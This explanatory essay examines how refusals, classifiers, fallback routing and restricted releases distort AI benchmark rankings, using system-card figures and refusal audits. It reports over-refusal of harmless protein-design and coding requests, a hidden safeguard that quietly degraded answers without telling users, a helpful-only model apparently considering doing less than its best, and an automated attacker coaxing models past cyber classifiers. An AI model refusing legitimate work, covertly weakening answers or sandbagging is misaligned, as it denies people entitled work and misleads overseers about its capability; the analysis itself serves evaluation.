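# Telling a real capability lead from a difference in safeguards and caution

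## How caution enters a capability comparison

A capability comparison ranks AI systems by what they can do, such as answer exam questions, write software or drive a car across a city. Their developers also take precautions against harm, some more than others. One chatbot refuses to answer questions about viruses that a rival's chatbot answers. One company keeps a supervisor in its driverless taxis, while another runs them without one. Does a product with fewer refusals, less monitoring or less supervision than its competitors look more capable than it is?

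A developer's caution often makes its model look less capable in a comparison. The effect ranges from too small to measure to large enough to reverse the ranking, depending on what the test contains and where the precaution is applied. Sometimes caution has the opposite effect, and the more cautious developer gets credit for a lead that no outsider can check.

Most rankings are based on benchmarks. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines a benchmark as a standardised test for comparing AI systems on a fixed set of tasks. A leaderboard is a public table that ranks systems by their benchmark scores or by the votes of users who compare answers. Both methods give each system a single score, which reflects the developer's precautions as well as the system's skill.

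### Capability, performance and caution

Bengio and colleagues distinguish a model, the trained program that produces the answers, from a system, which is the model together with parts such as a chat window and content filters. Skill comes mostly from the model, but much of the caution comes from the other parts, and the public normally uses the whole system. A comparison therefore needs one term for what the technology can do and another for what people get from it.

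| Term | Meaning | Chatbot example | Driving example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Underlying capability | What a system can do when a tester tries it properly and no safeguard stops it | The model can explain how a virus enters a cell | The car can cross town with nobody ready to take over |
| Delivered performance | What a user gets from the system as released, safeguards included | A student who asks about the virus gets a refusal | The trip ends six streets short, at the edge of the permitted area |
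| Safeguard | Anything a developer adds to prevent harm | A filter that stops questions about explosives | A supervisor with a stop button |
| Deployment caution | A developer's choices about when, where, to whom and under what supervision to release a system | Security firms get the model months before the public | The taxis run in one district and only in dry weather |
| Risk tolerance | How much chance of harm a developer accepts in return for more use or better performance | Letting through a few more dangerous answers so as to refuse fewer nurses | Accepting a somewhat higher crash rate so as to remove the supervisor sooner |

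Two developers with the same risk tolerance can have different refusal rates. Suppose each accepts that one dangerous request in a thousand will get through. If one has a more accurate filter, it can stay within that limit while blocking far fewer harmless requests. Its chatbot will refuse less and score higher because its filter is better, but someone who looked only at the refusals might conclude that this developer is more reckless.

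Whether a model tries a task "properly", as the definition of underlying capability requires, also depends on elicitation, which is the use of particular prompts, tools and supporting software to draw out a model's abilities. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, argues that a capability claim without a description of this set-up is really a claim about a testing configuration. It cites work by METR, an independent evaluator, which found that on some multi-step tasks, changing the elicitation affected results much more than changing the model version. Anyone comparing two systems should therefore check that both had the same tools and time before attributing a gap to caution.

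Even with identical tools, a refusal and a wrong answer are different kinds of evidence about capability, though most benchmarks score both as zero. Being able to do something means, roughly, that you would succeed if you tried. A locksmith who tries to open a door and fails has therefore given some evidence that they can't open it, but one who refuses to touch a stranger's door has not.

### Four places where caution acts

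Caution first enters during training, when developers reward a model for declining requests such as one for a nerve agent recipe. The habit of refusing becomes part of the model itself, and the model can then also refuse harmless requests that share a word with harmful ones. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026), a large audit of language models, gives the example "How do I kill a Python process?", a routine question about closing a running program. If a benchmark contains such a question, a refusal counts as a failure. The size of this effect is hard to state for a model in general, because the audit found that a model that looks well calibrated on one set of prompts may refuse heavily on another.

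Developers can also add classifiers, separate AI systems that screen a model's requests or answers and stop those they flag. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and had an older, weaker model answer the flagged requests. A classifier can lower a model's score by blocking questions, or make the score partly reflect another model's answers.

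A safeguard can also weaken a model's answers without any notice to the user. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, relayed a report that Anthropic's own documentation described such a policy for its new models. They would recognise requests aimed at developing frontier language models and "limit effectiveness" without telling the user. After an outcry, Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that it would make this safeguard visible. Under the original policy, a tester who ran affected tasks would have seen a mediocre answer with no refusal to count, and would reasonably have marked the model down for lack of skill.

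Classifier settings also change over time. Anthropic wrote that Fable 5.1's safeguards block fewer harmless requests by mistake than Fable 5's did at launch, though they are still more likely to trigger than those of Opus 5, another of its models. Part of any rise in score from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 could therefore come from fewer mistaken blocks. Because settings differ between models from the same company, a single "caution discount" for each developer would be wrong.

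Approval steps are part of the product. They require people to review and approve a system's actions before it carries them out, an arrangement that Bengio and colleagues call a human in the loop. This matters most for agents, AI systems that work through long tasks with tools. For example, two coding agents might each need 20 minutes of work to repair a website, but one asks permission ten times and its user takes a minute to reply each time. In a filmed demonstration, that agent looks slower because it finishes in 30 minutes and the other finishes in 20. In an automated test where nobody can reply, it may stop at the first request and score zero.

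Caution also enters a comparison through a last route, the developer's decision about when to release a model and to whom. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the spring of 2026, Anthropic described heavy internal use for coding and other work, while only certain customers had access. A leaderboard restricted to generally available models would have ranked the company by a weaker model than the one its own engineers were using. A newspaper headline about the restricted model would have made the company look stronger than the leaderboard did.

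### Eighty against sixty-eight

In a hypothetical comparison, models A and B take a benchmark of 100 tasks, and each can solve 80 of them. A's safeguards block none of the tasks. B's safeguards block 15, of which B would have solved 12. The benchmark counts a blocked task as a failure, so A scores 80 and B scores 68. A appears to have a 12-point lead even though the two models are equally capable.

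A safeguard lowers a model's score by the share of tasks it blocks multiplied by the share of those tasks that the model would have solved, here 0.15 × 0.80 = 0.12. The loss is zero if the model would have failed all the blocked tasks anyway, and largest if the safeguard happens to block tasks in the model's best subject.

A third model, C, can solve only 72 tasks but blocks none. It scores 72, four points above B, although B can solve eight more tasks. The order of two models flips whenever the loss from blocking is larger than the true lead. When the leading systems are a point or two apart, a few blocked questions are enough to flip it. If B's system instead hands its 15 blocked tasks to a weaker model that solves six of them, the system scores 74, which doesn't measure the capability of either model.

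Real testers usually don't have the example's figure of 12, the number of blocked tasks that B would have solved without the safeguard. If they know only that B solved 68 tasks and that the safeguard blocked 15, they can conclude that B could have solved between 68 and 83 without it. A solved 80, so they can't tell which is ahead.

In practice, the number of points a model loses to caution varies greatly with the subject of the test. *HealMed* (2026), an evaluation of language models on medical questions in several languages, counted explicit refusals by four commercial models. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, had the highest rate, 0.44 percent across nine languages, and Google's Gemini-3-Flash had none. At such rates, refusals can lower a score by less than half a point, so they could hardly explain a visible gap. But they were not spread evenly across languages. With 400 answers per language,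 GPT-4o's rates work out to about 16 refusals, 14 of them in Zulu and Swahili and none in English. *HealMed* warns that such differences may reflect a provider's policy as well as a model's ability.

According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, Vals AI, a company that runs its own benchmarks, reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100 percent of biology and cybersecurity questions. Anthropic had said that refusals occurred in under 5 percent of sessions on average. The figures are compatible because most people's sessions don't involve biology or cybersecurity, while some benchmarks consist almost entirely of questions on those subjects.

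For a hospital laboratory whose daily work falls among the 15 blocked tasks, 68 is closer to the truth than 80, and A's lead is real. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* takes roughly this view, arguing that the more important question is how much of a model's capability its users receive. The mistake is to use the 68 to answer a different question, such as which company has the stronger technology or which will be ahead next year. The opposite mistake is to assume that a model's capability score describes what users will receive. When Anthropic published its benchmark results for Fable 5, the newsletter Interconnects cautioned in *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* that the public would not necessarily get those scores, since the filters would send some prompts to the weaker model.

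### When caution makes a developer look further ahead

Refusals lower a model's score, but a withheld model has no public score at all, and the information people use instead may make the developer look better than it should. Suppose a company has an internal model that solves 90 tasks and sells one that solves 80, while its rival sells its best model, which solves 85. The rival leads by five tasks on the leaderboard. Then the company announces that its internal model is too dangerous to release. The press now reports that the company is ahead, and readers can't tell whether it leads by five tasks, fifteen or none.

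Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported from more than two dozen sources that Anthropic and OpenAI both hold unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. As evidence, Mills points to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematics problem that had stood for over 150 years, which an Anthropic mathematician presented with the help of an unreleased version of Claude. Outsiders can check a proof, so the model's strength in mathematics is beyond serious doubt. But one proof does not show how the model compares with rivals' unreleased systems, and a company that says little about its internal work will be missing from any such comparison.

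Some observers suspect that the warnings are a form of advertising. The AI critic Gary Marcus, in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, noted that Anthropic's valuation rose sharply after it called Mythos too dangerous to release, and that two months later a version with guardrails was on sale. This does not show that the warning raised the valuation, since a strong model would do that with or without one. The business newsletter Stratechery, in *Anthropic’s Safety Superpower*, expressed sympathy for the cynics but still found the released model very impressive. Whether a warning is sincere, commercially useful, or both, only testing can establish the size of the capability lead.

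### Safety that cannot be subtracted

The case of A and B assumes that B would solve all 80 solvable tasks if someone lifted its safeguards. For chatbots, that assumption is mostly right. A model that declines to explain how a toxin works still has the chemistry it learned, and Anthropic supplies the same underlying model as Fable 5, with its full safeguards, and as Mythos 5, with some of them lifted for selected users. Because safeguards of this kind are separable from skill, one can, at least in principle, measure the model with and without them and take the difference.

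Caution can't always be separated cleanly from capability. A chatbot may answer only half a question, or answer vaguely behind a disclaimer. When *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* compared two AI judges that sorted answers into refusals and compliance, their disagreements were concentrated on such replies. The separation is even harder with agents, because an agent that confirms a backup exists before deleting a database is both being careful and doing the job well. A speed test that removes this check would measure an agent that does the job less well.

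In driving, caution is mostly part of the skill. Driving well includes avoiding crashes, so a car that slows for a child near the kerb is showing both skill and caution. Other precautions are separate from the driving, and we can imagine removing them, such as the supervisor, the boundary of the service area and the rule about rain. Comparisons between Tesla and Waymo, two American companies with driverless taxis, involve both kinds of caution, which is one reason they are hard to settle.

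Suppose one self-driving car takes 20 seconds on average to cross a junction and crashes once in 100,000 crossings, while another takes 30 seconds at the same junction and crashes once in a million. To remove the effect of the second car's extra caution, we would have to know how long it would take if its developer accepted the first car's crash rate. The four measured figures are consistent with 18 seconds, which would make it the better driver at equal risk, and with 25, which would make it the worse one.

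## The same model tested with and without its safeguards

Developers have tested some language models both with and without their safeguards. The difference between a model's two scores is called the safeguard gap.

Testing the same model with and without its safeguards shows their effect more clearly than comparing models from two companies. Two companies' models differ in size, training data and much else, so a gap between them has many possible causes. Both runs of the same model use the same weights, the learned numbers that determine how it answers. If the tasks, tools and time limits also match, only the safeguards and chance can explain a difference.

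### One model under two names

The best-documented pair is Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which have the same weights. Mythos 5 has some safeguards lifted, and Anthropic gave it only to vetted organisations that defend important software.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two models, the technical report that accompanied the launch, describes a two-stage cyber classifier. A probe, a detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a second language model. The results from the probe and the second model together determine whether to block the conversation. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request goes to the older model, Opus 4.8, and the user gets a notice. Programmers who call Fable 5 directly get a block and a stated reason instead, unless they turn on the fallback.

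Testers can therefore measure Fable 5 with or without its fallback, and Anthropic's own scores include it. The outside evaluator Artificial Analysis puts the label "Default Fallback" next to the model's name on its page for a later version, *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)*, so readers at least know which setup they are looking at.

Mythos 5 went through the same training as Fable 5 and still declines most harmful requests. On Anthropic's standard set of harmful prompts, 97.09 percent of its responses were harmless, against 96.94 percent for Fable 5. A gap between the two models therefore measures how much the added classifiers lower performance, but not any performance both models lost through their shared training.

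### The paired scores

The June card's summary table gives scores for the model both with and without safeguards on only four tests. Opus 4.8 also matters here because it finishes the work that Fable 5 is not allowed to do.

| Test | Kind of task | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Safeguard gap | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing faults in real software | 95.5 | 95 | 0.5 | 88.6 |
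| SWE-bench Pro | Harder repairs across several files | 80.3 | 80 | 0.3 | 69.2 |
| OSWorld-Verified | Operating a desktop computer | 85.0 | 85.0 | 0.0 | 83.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Coding and other work at a command line | 88.0 | 84.3 | 3.7 | 82.7 |

When the classifier diverts tasks to a fallback model, the safeguard gap is the share of tasks diverted multiplied by the difference between the two models' success rates on those tasks. A small gap can therefore mean that the classifier diverted few tasks, or that Opus 4.8, the fallback, did almost as well on them.

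On OSWorld, Opus 4.8 is only 1.6 points behind Mythos 5, so even if the classifier had diverted a random quarter of the tasks, the expected loss would have been only 0.4 points. A gap of zero is therefore weak evidence that the classifier diverted few or no tasks. SWE-bench Pro is more informative because Opus 4.8 trails by 11.1 points. The loss of 0.3 points there is what we would expect if fewer than 3 percent of tasks had fallen back to Opus 4.8. Fable 5's public score is therefore a good measure of its underlying capability in ordinary software repair.

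Most other rows of the table have a score for only one of the two forms. The mathematics results are for Mythos 5, and the results on FrontierCode, a coding test from the company Cognition, are for Fable 5. The Legal Agent Benchmark row has scores for both, 16.9 for Mythos 5 and 13.3 for Fable 5, but they aren't directly comparable because Mythos 5 was tested on the public questions and Fable 5 on a held-out set.

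The June card gives no Fable 5 score for ProgramBench, a test in which an agent must rebuild a finished program from its behaviour, without the source code. Anthropic left Fable 5 out because the cyber classifiers block this kind of task. Anthropic also excluded 34 tasks with unreliable grading. On the remaining 166, Mythos 5 scored between 84 and 93 percent, and Opus 4.8 between 79 and 88 percent. A survey of published Fable 5 scores would therefore miss one of the tests where the safeguards matter most.

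### The missing points on Terminal-Bench

Anthropic ran Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8 five times on each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.1, for a total of 445 trials per model. In 20.9 percent of Fable 5's trials, a safeguard was triggered and Opus 4.8 took over for the rest of the trial. That is 93 trials if Fable 5 also had 445. Anthropic reported a much lower rate for its customers, under 5 percent of sessions.

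The simplest prediction treats Fable 5 as a mixture, with Mythos 5's success rate on 79.1 percent of the trials and Opus 4.8's on the other 20.9 percent:

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9

Fable 5 scored 84.3. The mixture accounts for 1.1 points of the 3.7-point gap and leaves 2.6 unexplained, or about 12 trials in 445.

The classifier may tend to stop the harder tasks, but that would explain the full 3.7-point gap only if Opus 4.8 trailed Mythos 5 by more on those tasks than on the full test. If the diverted tasks were equally harder for both models, Mythos 5 would also have failed more of them, and the predicted gap would still be 1.1 points. To produce the whole gap, Opus 4.8 would have to trail by 3.7 ÷ 0.209, or about 18 points, on the diverted tasks, compared with 5.3 points on the full test. The two models would then be only 2 points apart on the tasks that the classifier didn't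 stop.

This is plausible because the classifier looks for activity that resembles hacking, and the two models perform very differently on some hacking tests. paddo (2026) also reports in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, a post on a personal software blog, that users thought Fable 5 had become less intelligent when it returned from a suspension in July. According to paddo, outside testing then showed that the weights were unchanged and that a classifier was routing the hardest tasks to Opus 4.8.

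Switching models in the middle of a task could also hurt performance. Opus 4.8 takes over a half-finished job, with files it didn't write, a plan it didn't make and less time left. But it could also benefit from a stronger model's earlier work, so the direction of the effect is uncertain. To separate the two explanations, a tester could give Opus 4.8 the diverted tasks from the beginning and compare the results.

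Chance also affects the scores. If we treat the 445 trials as independent, each score has a standard error of 1.5 to 1.8 points, and the difference between Mythos 5 and Fable 5 has a standard error of about 2.3 points. Two equally good systems would differ by 3.7 points or more about one time in nine. The 2.6 points that the mixture leaves unexplained may also be due to chance, which would produce a discrepancy at least that large more than one time in five.

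The trials aren't independent, because five attempts at one task tend to go the same way. On a related test, Terminal-Bench-Science, Anthropic later found that for two-thirds of the tasks, a given model succeeded either at least 80 percent of the time or at most 20 percent of the time. If the same is true of Terminal-Bench 2.1, chance affects a comparison on these 89 tasks less than the calculation suggests, but the uncertainty about other command-line work is larger. Results for each task would narrow this down much better than two averages.

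A gap of this size is large enough to matter in a ranking. GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, had a best score of 83.4, so Mythos 5 led it by 4.6 points and Fable 5 by 0.9. On these figures, the safeguards removed four-fifths of Anthropic's visible lead. However, small differences in set-up have effects of a similar size. Harbor, which maintains the benchmark's leaderboard, measured GPT-5.5 at 81 percent, while Anthropic measured it at 83 percent with the same supporting software and effort setting.

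### Tests that the classifiers block almost entirely

Safeguards can make a very large difference to results on cybersecurity tests. In ExploitBench, a model tries to turn 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code in the Chrome browser into working attacks, and earns up to 16 marks for progress on each. Mythos 5 earned 78 percent of the marks and Opus 4.8 earned 40 percent. Anthropic also ran the test with Fable 5's safeguards, which flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns.

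Anthropic then published no cyber scores for Fable 5, on the grounds that its classifiers fire so consistently that its performance is nearly identical to Opus 4.8's. If so, we can use Opus 4.8's scores as a stand-in and estimate the gap:

- On ExploitBench it is about 38 points.
- On a test of attacks against the Firefox browser it is about 80, since Mythos 5 produced a full working exploit in 88.4 percent of trials and Opus 4.8 in 8.8 percent.
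- On CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce known flaws from a description, it is under 6, with scores of 83.8 and 78.1.

The classifiers are the same in all three cases. The gap varies because Opus 4.8, the fallback model, is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at reproducing a known flaw but far worse at building an attack on Firefox. So the size of a safeguard gap depends on the fallback model as much as on the safeguard. The gap is even larger with no fallback. At launch, Anthropic also ran cyber tests in a mode that blocked the flagged responses, and Fable 5 made no progress in those tests.

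In another experiment, Anthropic wrote a set of short hacking tasks that older models could usually complete, so that a failure would point to the safeguards and not to a lack of skill. An automated attacker then tried to coax each model through the tasks, with up to 400 turns and the freedom to rewind after a block. It succeeded on 73 percent of tasks with Opus 4.7, 57 percent with Opus 4.8 and 5 percent with Fable 5. A reader who treated these results as a skills test would see a steep decline in hacking ability, whereas the Firefox results suggest that ability increased.

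Differences in safeguards can also exaggerate a model's lead over another company's model. On ExploitBench, GPT-5.5 scored 34 percent, 44 points below Mythos 5. But Anthropic tested Mythos 5 with all its safeguards switched off, and warned that its results may not be comparable with leaderboard entries for models tested as released. If OpenAI's safeguards were active when GPT-5.5 was tested, they could account for some of the gap.

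### Versions 5.1 and 5.2

Anthropic kept the arrangement for the next two versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for version 5.1, from September, gives both models' scores on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a newer test of 66 tasks with an emphasis on science and engineering. Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9 percent over 660 trials, and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 percent over 990. The gap of 5.1 points is just over twice its standard error of about 2.5, so it is less likely to be due to chance than the gap in June. The older pair scored 45 and 42 percent on the same test. All three gaps on Terminal-Bench tests are in the same direction, which makes a real loss of a few points likely.

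According to paddo, Anthropic attributed the 5.1 points, in a footnote to its launch table, to cyber safeguards that fired on tasks that didn't involve cybersecurity. If so, false alarms caused most of this gap, and a more accurate classifier could recover the points without letting through any more attacks.

The gap was larger for version 5.1 than for Fable 5, even though version 5.1's safeguards raise fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch. The change, from 3 points to 5.1 points, is well within the noise, so I wouldn't put much weight on any explanation of it. Part of the reason could be that a stronger model loses more each time a weaker one replaces it, unless the fallback model improves as quickly.

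In the September ProgramBench results, the public models scored 87.6 percent (Fable 5.1) and 86.3 percent (Fable 5). Fable 5's score falls within the June ranges of both Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, so we can't tell from it which of those two models did most of the work. Anthropic had also changed the scoring since June, dropping the six-hour time limit and counting only checks that the original program passes.

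Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) again describes November's version as a single underlying model, with stronger cyber and biology safeguards in Fable. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's review of the new system card, also treats Mythos's more permissive safeguards as the only difference. But the main launch table put the two forms in one column. *Claude Fable 5.2 is out* (Vonk, 2026), a launch-day blog post, points out that the cybersecurity and biology figures in the Fable column belong to Mythos 5.2, and that the table lists Opus 5.5 beside them as "without safeguards".

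This is a reasonable way to compare underlying capability, since both models were run without the safeguards on those tests, but it misleads a customer who reads down the column and expects those scores from Fable. In *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, Franzen (2026) found that one of the two new models led on 13 of the table's 15 lines. That count describes what Anthropic's technology can do, but the public cannot buy all of that technology.

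The November figures also show why both runs in a pair need the same settings. On FrontierCode 2.0, Fable 5.2 scored 45.3 percent at its "high" effort setting and 49.1 percent at the next setting up. That 3.8-point difference is unrelated to safeguards, but it is as large as the June gap on Terminal-Bench.

### Restricted models from other companies

Comparing OpenAI's restricted-access GPT-6 Cyber with its general model, GPT-6 Astra, would measure the effect of safeguards only if the two shared their weights and took the same test. If OpenAI had given the cyber model extra training in security work, the difference in their results would reflect both added skill and fewer safeguards.

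Companies may also use different tasks for the same test. Franzen notes that Anthropic and OpenAI did so for CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test on which Anthropic compared Mythos 5.2 with GPT-6 Cyber. In early November, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was available only in a limited release that began with selected security teams, and limited access alone doesn't provide scores with and without safeguards. Adding Anthropic's 4 or 5 points on Terminal-Bench to a rival's score as a standard correction would be a mistake.

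### What the classifiers cost to run

Classifiers also use computing power and wrongly refuse some harmless requests. Anthropic modelled its cyber safeguards on an earlier system. Its researchers reported in *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma et al., 2025) that the earlier system's classifiers raised refusals in ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and added 23.7 percent to the computation needed to run the model.

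*Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a successor system that needs much less computation. Like the cascade in Fable 5, it checks every exchange with a lightweight probe and sends only suspicious ones to a classifier that needs more computation. The paper reports that the system used one-fortieth of the computation of a baseline that ran a full classifier on every exchange, and that it refused 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic. Most of the saving comes from the probe, which reuses activity that the model has already computed.

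Those systems covered a narrow range of topics, mainly chemical and biological weapons, while Fable 5's classifiers cover much more. Anthropic made Fable 5 fall back on most requests about biology and chemistry because it preferred to release the model early with overly broad safeguards. The number of false alarms therefore partly results from a decision about timing, and it may fall without any change in the model.

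Refusal rates may not show this loss. On harmless prompts about sensitive subjects, Fable 5 refused 0.01 percent of the time and Opus 4.8 refused 0.35 percent, which makes Fable 5 look less restricted. But a request that falls back to Opus 4.8 still gets an answer, so it may not be counted as a refusal. Refusal rates also depend on the model's instructions. With the standing instructions that Anthropic uses on its website, both models refused 0.49 percent of the time.

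Prices don't show the computing cost of the extra classifiers either. Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at the same price, with no visible surcharge for the model that has them.

### Whether safety training lowers ability

The hidden safeguard that weakened Fable 5's answers about developing AI models altered the model's capabilities as it ran. According to Anthropic, early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated reasoning failures. The company soon replaced the safeguard with a fallback.

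Safety training might also make a model permanently worse at a subject such as mathematics, even if the model never refuses a mathematics question. Researchers call this loss of capability the alignment tax. Comparing Fable with Mythos wouldn't show this loss, because both have had the same safety training.

The early evidence is now mostly of historical interest. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) reports that OpenAI's GPT-3 became worse at some standard tests of reading and translation after it was trained on people's preferences. Mixing ordinary text back into the training greatly reduced the loss. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant* (Bai and colleagues, 2022) found that similar training made Anthropic's small models much worse on tests, while larger ones improved on many.

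The question arose again with reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. Training them on curt refusals might teach them to stop thinking early in general. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained reasoning models further on one of two sets of safety examples. The first set showed the model reasoning at length about the request, and the second showed it having a brief fixed thought and then refusing. Average accuracy on mathematics and science questions fell by about 7 percentage points with the first set and about 31 with the second, but the second set also made the models much safer than the first did.

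Wang, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *STAR-1*, achieved a far better tradeoff between safety and reasoning by training models on 1,000 carefully selected examples with explicit reasoning about safety rules. The models' scores rose by an average of 40 percent on four safety tests and fell by an average of 1.1 percent on five reasoning tests.

Safety training does reduce capability in some experiments, but the size of the loss depends heavily on the training recipe. Both teams added safety training to a finished model that anyone can download. A large company can mix safety examples with reasoning tasks throughout training and check for losses along the way, so neither the 31-point loss nor the 1-point loss is a good estimate for a commercial model. We also shouldn't assume that the developer that does the most safety training loses the most capability.

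### Helpful-only models

The natural way to measure the tax in a commercial model would be to compare it with a version that never learned to refuse. Developers do make such versions, which they call "helpful-only" because the training rewards helping with requests and leaves out the part that teaches the model to decline harmful ones.

Helpful-only versions are mainly used to assess danger. If a model refuses to help make a biological weapon, an evaluator still doesn't know whether it could help, and someone who steals the weights or gets around the refusals might still get that help. For Mythos 5, Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version in its expert attack exercises, its trials of how much the model helps people plan such weapons, and its automated tests on known biological agents. It ran other biology tests on the final model because refusals weren't lowering the scores there.

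Anthropic didn't directly compare the performance of the helpful-only version and the final Mythos 5. It expected their dangerous capabilities to be broadly similar, which is a sensible guess, but a direct comparison could have measured the alignment tax in a leading model.

Even with both scores, the difference would be harder to interpret than the gap between Fable and Mythos. The helpful-only version has different weights and came from an earlier point in training, so the final model may have gained skills since then. Removing refusal training can also change other habits, such as how readily a model follows instructions or how long it keeps trying. On a small fraction of the harmful or dual-use biology tasks, Anthropic saw the helpful-only version consider refusing or doing less than its best, so its score may still understate what the weights are capable of.

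## How to score refused and blocked questions

Most outside evaluators can't run a model with its safeguards off, so they test the released version. When it refuses a question, they must give it a zero, score another model's answer instead, or leave the question unscored. This choice can determine the ranking of a model that refuses a third of the questions, though it hardly matters for one that refuses one in a thousand.

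### How far refusal rates differ

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on the same 141 protein-design requests, grouped into 47 sets of three. The requests in a set share a task, such as designing a small protein that binds tightly to a target, and differ only in the target: a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous germ such as tuberculosis, or one from the most tightly controlled pathogens and toxins. Each model got every request five times, with the same short instruction to act as a helpful research assistant.

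The table gives the percentage of requests that nine of the models refused.

| Model | Harmless target | Dangerous germ | Controlled pathogen or toxin | All requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 (Moonshot AI) | 91.5 | 97.0 | 95.3 | 94.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (Anthropic) | 76.6 | 96.2 | 100.0 | 90.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | 33.3 | 91.5 | 100.0 | 75.0 |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 57.9 | 51.9 | 87.7 | 65.8 |
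| Grok 4.20 (xAI) | 3.0 | 54.0 | 81.7 | 46.3 |
| GPT-5.4 Mini (OpenAI) | 4.3 | 15.7 | 42.1 | 20.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (Google) | 3.8 | 2.6 | 17.0 | 7.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (DeepSeek) | 0.0 | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B (Meta) | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

If a benchmark consisted of these requests and counted refusals as zero, Kimi K2.6 could score at most 5.4 percent, however much biology it knew. Llama 3.3, a weaker model included as a control, could score up to 99.9 percent.

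A high refusal rate doesn't always mean better protection. Grok 4.20 refused most requests about controlled pathogens and very few about harmless proteins, while Kimi K2.6 refused nearly everything. Refusals on harmless targets more than doubled between Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Both versions already refused every request in the most dangerous group, so in this test the extra refusals blocked legitimate work and stopped almost no additional dangerous requests.

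The refusal rates reflect the route by which a customer reaches a model as well as the model itself. Of 2,223 refusals from Anthropic's models, 2,218 carried the same reason code, which suggests a filter with a few stock replies. The wording of the standing instructions may also greatly change the refusal rate an evaluator measures for the same model. When Weidener and colleagues tried other instructions on five models, the rates changed by at most 6.7 percentage points for the two Anthropic models and by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three.

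### Four scoring rules

Three quantities are enough to describe the usual scoring methods. Let b be the share of questions that the safeguards block, a the model's accuracy on the questions it answers, and f the fallback model's accuracy on the blocked ones.

- **Zero-scored:** (1 − b)a. Every blocked question counts as a failure.
- **With fallback:** (1 − b)a + bf. The weaker model's correct answers count too.
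- **Answered-only:** a. The evaluator drops the blocked questions.
- **Bounds:** from (1 − b)a to (1 − b)a + b. The model would have failed all the blocked questions at one end and solved them all at the other.

The bounds always differ by b, the share of questions that were blocked, so the model's underlying capability is uncertain by that amount unless the evaluator has further evidence about the blocked questions.

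Fable 5's score on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, depended heavily on how refusals were counted. According to Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026), the model refused so often that Vals AI ran it with Opus 4.8 as a fallback, and the pair scored 93.18 percent. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that this put Fable 5 in second place, and that counting refusals as failures gave it 55.56 percent and 94th place.

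If both scores come from one run, we can use them to bound b, the share of questions the safeguards blocked. The 37.62-point difference between the scores is bf, the fallback's contribution. If Opus 4.8 got every blocked question right, b is 37.6 percent, and if it missed any, b is higher. Fable 5 answered 55.56 percent of the whole test correctly without help, so b is at most 44.4 percent. Dividing 55.56 percent by the share that Fable 5 answered, 1 − b, gives an answered-only score between 89 and 100 percent.

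We can narrow this down with Opus 4.8's own score. Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* lists 92.42 percent, which appears to be for GPQA. If Opus 4.8 did equally well on the questions passed to it, the safeguards blocked about 41 percent of the test and Fable 5 got about 94 percent of the rest right. That would mean Fable 5, in 94th place, did about as well on the questions it was allowed to answer as the system in second place.

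Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives enough detail to work out all four results for Fable 5.1 on two more tests in Vals AI's suite. Fallback models helped with 23 of 267 attempts on Terminal-Bench 2.1 and 195 of 262 on SRE Bench. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Scoring rule | GPQA Diamond, Fable 5 | Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5.1 | SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-scored | 55.6 | 79.0 | 10.7 |
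| With fallback | 93.2 | 85.0 | 22.9 |
| Answered-only | 89 to 100 | 86.5 | 41.8 |
| Bounds | 55.6 to about 96 | 79.0 to 87.6 | 10.7 to 85.1 |

On SRE Bench, Fable 5.1 solved 28 of the 67 tasks it completed alone, and the fallback-assisted runs solved 32 of 195. Its score is 11 percent if all the fallback-assisted runs count as failures, 23 percent if their successes count, and 42 percent if they are excluded. Its underlying capability could be as high as 85 percent, if it could have solved all 195 alone. On Terminal-Bench, the same scoring rules give results less than eight points apart, because the safeguards intervened on only 9 percent of attempts.

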